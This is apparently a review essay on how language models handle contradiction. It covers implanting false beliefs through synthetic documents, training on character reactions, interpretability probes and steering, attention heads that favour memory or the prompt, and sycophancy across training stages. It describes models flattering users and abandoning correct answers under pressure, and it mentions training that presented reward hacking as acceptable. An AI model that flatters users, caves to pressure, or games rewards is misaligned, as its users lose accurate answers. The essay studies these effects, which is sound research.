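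Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two routes. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, and each document stated its fact in a marked place at the start. They wanted the model to treat any new claim placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, this model abandoned the claim more often than models trained on that particular claim.

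However, training a model on a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various things were real, including Hogwarts and an invented "Ondari River". The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional, perhaps because a label had always marked the false claim. Here again, a model's beliefs are less separate than a person's, since someone who reads the wrong baking temperature in every cookbook has no reason to start believing that fictional places are real.

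Even thorough training of this kind may not change what a model does. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that if the model thought reward hacking was acceptable, learning to do it would not make the model harmful in other ways, but the documents did not prevent this harm.

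### Training on a character's reactions

These experiments all trained models on claims about the world, but Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained them on first-person reactions, such as how somebody feels about a late bus. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

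For each of six core beliefs, three negative and three positive, researchers trained ten models on about 343 short reactions to everyday situations. The reactions expressed the belief but almost never named it. The models then answered questions about new situations by choosing among six replies, one for each belief. These questions were about matters the training had not covered, such as why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time.

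The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on "capable" ones, on factual questions that both kinds of model could answer. They were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. A person with little confidence might do the same. But the training didn't change how much the models conformed to others, although one might expect people who think themselves incapable to conform more.

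It is less certain that the models acquired a belief about themselves. Their judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in training, shifted about as much as their judgements about themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, much of the shift remained when Wu and colleagues replaced the situation with a neutral one. After they subtracted that part, the rest of the shift was 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model may mostly have become more likely to produce a certain kind of sentence, whatever the situation.

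The human evidence also supports the theory only in part. Wu and colleagues gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to 515 adults. Those with signs of depression chose negative replies on 36% of items, compared with 19% for the others. But people who chose "incapable" replies on one kind of question were hardly more likely to choose "incapable" than another negative belief on the next kind. The trained models kept the negative beliefs further apart than these people did. This is unsurprising, because each model had learned from one belief at a time, while few people hold only one negative belief about themselves. Wu and colleagues didn't test how the trained models respond to evidence against the belief. In Beck's account, people with depression tend to discount such evidence, for example by attributing a good exam result to luck.

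## What happens inside the model, and which explanations fit

Training experiments show which reactions a model can learn, but not how it produces them when someone contradicts it. With open models, researchers can record and alter the internal activity that produces an answer, which they can hardly do with people. This helps them distinguish between explanations that predict much the same behaviour.

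### Reading, changing and switching off

A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. Some of these additions come from attention heads, small components that bring in information from earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each possible next piece of text.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the list. Researchers record the list, *h*, at one layer for many examples in which they already know the property, such as whether a statement is true. They then fit a weight for each number, so that the probe can calculate

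probability = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* · *h* is the weighted sum, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present in the model's activity, but the model may not use it.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained probes on three small Llama 3 models to detect whether an answer relied on learned knowledge or on a contradicting statement in the prompt. The probes did well on tasks like those in their training. Probes trained on trivia questions and tested on programming tasks had accuracy close to chance (50%) at most layers, with a peak of 80.65% in the largest model. Much of what the probes detected was therefore probably specific to the task rather than a general sign of conflict.

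Researchers have to change a state to find out whether a model uses it. In steering, they subtract the average activity for one kind of example from the average for another, then add some multiple of the difference while the model runs. In patching, they replace the activity in one run with activity from another. If the answers change as expected, the altered activity influences them. But a strong intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and changing a state that a probe detects well may still have little effect on the answers. The best steering result Bae and colleagues report was only 12.6% better than a random baseline.

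Researchers can also switch off a part of the model by setting its output to zero. If the answer changes, the part contributed to that answer, though it may have other functions for other inputs. If the answer doesn't change, another part may have compensated.

### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

An early study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), suggested that a model's choice between learned knowledge and context might depend on very few of its parts. The researchers gave older models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They measured how much each attention head raised the score of "Warsaw" or "London". One of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B, which they called a memory head, consistently favoured the memorised answer. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7,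 the model gave the city stated in the prompt for 88% of nearly 63,000 prompts and the memorised city for 4%.

The minus sign made the head push against Warsaw, so the result shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Moving answers towards the memorised city was harder. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also reported memory heads and context heads in the middle and late layers, and proposed that the two groups have mutually exclusive roles.

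That division did not hold when the type of conflict changed. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a single false sentence with a fluent passage supporting the same false claim. The table shows how much the four strongest context heads in Gemma 2B changed the probability of the false answer.

| Head | Single false sentence | Fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
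| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 points | +4 points |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 points | +8 points |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 points | −17 points |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 points | −13 points |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. Li and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. With the fluent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 3%. Intervening on the most useful component raised this to 12%, and intervening on the top three raised it to 24%. Surprisingly, intervening on the top ten raised it only to 14%.

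Part of the reversal could arise because a fluent passage makes the false answer so likely that almost any disturbance to the model lowers its probability, whatever the disturbed part normally does. Li's group found that removing nearly any layer's components helped the memorised answer after such a passage and hurt it when the prompt contained no false claim. But two heads' effects had the same sign in both situations, so this can't explain all the results.

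The behaviour these heads are supposed to control varies greatly with the wording of the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated Yu's questions about capitals on 31 models. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A preference for memory over context is therefore hardly a fixed trait of a model, let alone of one head. A more stable signal may exist. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), Minder and colleagues trained models to choose between context and prior knowledge, then found a single direction in one layer that could be adjusted to shift a model towards either. Different heads could contribute to such a signal in different situations, although the training may also have created it.

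### Where a user's opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the point inside a model at which a user's opinion changes its answer. They gave seven models four-option exam questions, sometimes preceded by "I believe the right answer is" and a wrong letter. When the opinion was included, the models chose that letter 63.7% of the time on average. To see how this happened in Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activity into an answer and applies it to each layer. This estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped there.

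In the first ten layers, neither answer was clearly ahead. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer gained strength when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer gained strength when they gave one.

Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge. But their own measurements show that, when the user had stated an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer. "Override" suggests a person who thinks "B" and says "C" to be polite. The model looks more like someone who never gets as far as B. The logit lens could have missed a correct answer that earlier layers held in a different form, so neither description is certain. (*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses a version of the lens that learns a separate conversion for each layer, which should reduce this problem.)

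The researchers also copied activity from one run into another. Inserting activity from a run without the opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, where the activity has almost become the answer, so these results are not strong causal evidence of how the opinion takes effect. A swap at around layer 16 would reveal more.

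The late shift may also have little to do with users. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the same lens to false statements about capitals that no user was defending, and the memorised and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Most factual answers seem to form late in the network, with or without social pressure.

### When models take back their own errors

A model can also contradict itself. When asked to name a politician born in New York City, it may answer "Hillary Clinton", although it gives a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected errors that the models had the knowledge to notice, using three models with seven or eight billion weights. They let each model continue writing after its wrong answer and recorded whether it took the answer back. The models retracted 11%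 to 26% of their errors on questions like the one about the politician, and 1.5% to 15% on questions about the children of named parents.

The researchers then trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated trivia and science questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it was mediocre at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. The models mostly retracted answers that their internal state marked as wrong. That state, which Yang and Jia call a momentary belief, often did not match the answers the models could give when asked separately.

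Steering this state towards "wrong" at the end of the answer made the models retract over 70% of the time, while steering it towards "right" reduced retractions to almost none. This is partly because the state influences whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stopped right after its answer to the politician questions 74% of the time. When steered towards "wrong", it almost never stopped there, and it often added details, such as a birthplace, that exposed the error.

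Yang and Jia got part of this effect without changing the model's internal state. They added the word "is" after the answer, so that Llama had to continue, and the share of errors it retracted rose from 26% to 57% on the politician questions, but did not rise on the questions about parents. This suggests that Llama sometimes fails to admit a mistake because it stops writing after the answer. With both the added word and the push towards "wrong", Llama retracted 97% of its errors, but about half of all its retractions were of correct answers, so the push made it retract more answers without making it better at recognising mistakes.

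Training on labelled examples worked better. The model then retracted 85% of its errors on the politician questions, and 78% of its retractions were justified. Training also made the model's internal state match the truth more closely, and the original steering direction still worked afterwards. The study did not include reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to correct an answer. It also doesn't show how models respond to criticism, because no user objected in these conversations.

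### Four explanations and their predictions

Most proposed explanations for how models react to contradictions fall into four groups. Each predicts that different features of the situation will affect how a model responds when somebody disagrees with its correct answer.

| Explanation | Source of the reaction | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model writes what a person in that position would write | Anything that matters to people, even if it is no evidence about the answer, such as being watched |
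| Continuation | Text in the context makes similar text more likely | The wording and amount of text, even if it is irrelevant or nobody endorses it |
| Reward for agreement | Training favoured replies that pleased users | Whether the user personally holds the view, and how much preference training the model received |
| Sound inference | A contradiction is evidence | The source's reliability and the model's own confidence, but nothing else |

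In a broad sense, every reply continues its context, as Cummins and colleagues pointed out about the Putin essays. So the continuation explanation makes a distinct prediction only in the narrow form given here. All four explanations can also be partly true, even of a single reply.

The essay experiment supports the idea that models imitate people, because GPT-4o's ratings changed more when it was given a choice, even though being offered a choice is no evidence about Putin. The models' bias towards answering "no" to moral questions is harder to explain as imitation, because people who answered the same questions did not show it. The Psych-201 results fit a modified version of the idea, in which pretraining teaches models to imitate people and post-training slightly weakens the imitation.

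The best evidence for continuation comes from experiments with irrelevant text. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which an unrelated passage before a question displaced the learned answer in over 60% of cases. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. This raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but in newer model families the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points. The word-completion experiment is also evidence against continuation, because the models didn't adopt a clearly unsuitable word even when ten invented participants had all chosen it.

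If models agree with users because training rewarded agreement, a user's own opinion should sway them more than somebody else's. Wang's group found this in all seven models, which agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average. But two of the seven, OPT and Pythia, are base models with no preference training, so the difference can't depend on that training. Perhaps the models learned this difference from ordinary conversation, where people respond to what the other person thinks.

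A more direct test is to measure sycophancy at each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* for SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. The table shows the results averaged over the three model families.

| | Base model | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
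|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Training on example conversations had already produced most of the increase in flattery, and the base models abandoned correct answers more often than any later version. OLMo's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a final training stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

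This is strong evidence against the usual account for these models, but it doesn't entirely rule out preference ratings as a cause. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the ratings did favour it. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote many of the example conversations, and the small models could have picked up a tendency to agree from those. All three models are small, and a company that trains heavily on users' ratings could get a different result, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests.

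A model that reasons soundly should yield to pressure less often when it is confident, and models generally do. Zhang and Chen report that InternLM3 8B almost never yielded once the right answer's probability exceeded the wrong one's by 0.6. But Qwen2.5 7B followed an insistent group more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain of the right answer, and no sensible estimate of the group's reliability would justify that.

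Other results also resist this explanation. In Wang's experiment, presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. Experts did have more influence than friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment, so models or prompts probably differ in this respect. Augenstein reports that false documents persuade models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that do. A careful reader would sooner accept a new prime minister than a new author for *Hamlet*. (Her group measured how far a model's answers shifted, and answers that already varied may have had less room to shift.)

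### The view that the model plays a character

Marks and colleagues propose a more specific version of the imitation explanation, in which post-training selects a character, the Assistant. If they are right, training can have effects well beyond the behaviour it rewards. For example, rewarding a flattering reply to a poem would make the Assistant more likely to be a flatterer, and a flatterer will also praise bad business plans.

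This view is compatible with the Psych-201 results because the character doesn't need to resemble the average person. Its distinctive prediction is that reactions should change together in ways that make sense for a character. For example, a model that becomes less sure of itself should apologise more, concede more and give up sooner.

Some evidence fits the idea that base models learn similar sets of characters and post-training selects different ones. Base models from three families wrote similar amounts of frustrated text, but their assistant versions differed sharply. Training models on the reactions of somebody who feels incapable also made them give up sooner, but it did not make them conform more.

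Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that the training data with the highest internal sycophancy scores tended to involve personas. This may not support the character view, because they derived their measure from prompts in which a person describes themselves and the model either does or doesn't pick the matching opinion. Data about personas could score highly because it involves following a description of somebody, even if it contains no flattery.

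To test the account, researchers could train a model to be stubborn about something trivial, such as restaurants, and then contradict it about capital cities. If training selects a character, the stubbornness should carry over to capital cities, perhaps along with a terser tone. If training only strengthens particular replies, the model should be stubborn mostly about restaurants.

### What might cause the human reactions

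Festinger proposed discomfort as the cause of attitude change in people, and others have proposed different causes. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a harmless pill before they wrote an essay against their own view. Those who expected the pill to make them tense could blame it for any unease, and they changed their attitudes much less. This suggests that unease normally helps to drive the change, though the 39-laboratory replication found no sign of that. For comparable evidence from a model, researchers would need to find an internal state that appears after it writes an essay against its own view and predicts the change in attitude, then show that removing the state prevents the change. GPT-4o, the model used in the essay experiment, does not have public weights, so outsiders cannot look for such a state.

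Other theories emphasise motives. People want to be right, but they also want to seem consistent, decent and competent, and they look harder for flaws in evidence that threatens this image. Experimenters can change these motives by changing the stakes. When Franzen and Mader paid people for correct answers, conformity fell. A language model has nothing comparable to gain during a conversation. But rewards during training shaped its weights, so it can behave as if it wanted approval even when it receives none.

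Social consequences, such as ridicule or conflict, are easier to vary. Deutsch and Gerard found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously, and four of six models likewise followed a group less when their vote was private.

A person who concedes to a group may privately accept its answer or only say it aloud. Yang and Jia's probe might help to show which of these a model's concession resembles. It would resemble going along in public if the model's internal state still marked its original answer as right while it conceded, and would look more like persuasion if that state changed too.

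Reconstructive memory is where models and people differ most clearly. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later, 32% of the "smashed" group remembered broken glass, compared with 14% of the "hit" group, though the film showed none. On Loftus's account, the question had become part of the memory. A false statement in a model's context does not change its weights, so any close counterpart to reconstructive memory would have to come from further training, as with the model that learned the gist of false posts about arson.

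### Similar behaviour and similar causes

Very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Gemma, for example, sometimes gave about the right weight to an adviser's disagreement only because two opposite errors cancelled out. Matyas and colleagues reproduced the classic dissonance results with an agent built to resolve inner conflict and with another that never checked for conflict. Matching behaviour therefore rules out explanations that predict something else, but several explanations usually still fit.

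One reply is that the underlying cause may not matter. Functionalist philosophers define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. Lehr and colleagues make this kind of claim about GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice. If a model concedes, resists and apologises under the same conditions as a person, then someone who understands people can predict what it will do, whether or not it feels anything. Psych-201 tests models in this way.

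This standard is reasonable but demanding. A functional likeness requires the internal states to have similar causes and effects, and a match between a few prompts and replies doesn't establish that. The retraction study comes closest, because changing the state that marked an answer as wrong changed what the model did next, much as a person who suddenly doubts an answer will check it. The causes of that state fit less well, because in most of the cases Yang and Jia collected, it didn't appear even though the model contained the information needed to catch the error.

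A comparison with people can predict how a language model behaves even if the two don't work alike, as long as conditions stay much the same. Similarly, a tide table can be reliable without modelling gravity, but only until someone builds a barrage across the estuary. Each new round of training is a comparable change for a language model. In Fouilhé's experiment, one assistant version of Ministral 3 gave the memorised capital 41 points more often than its base model, while the version trained for reasoning gave it 14 points less often.
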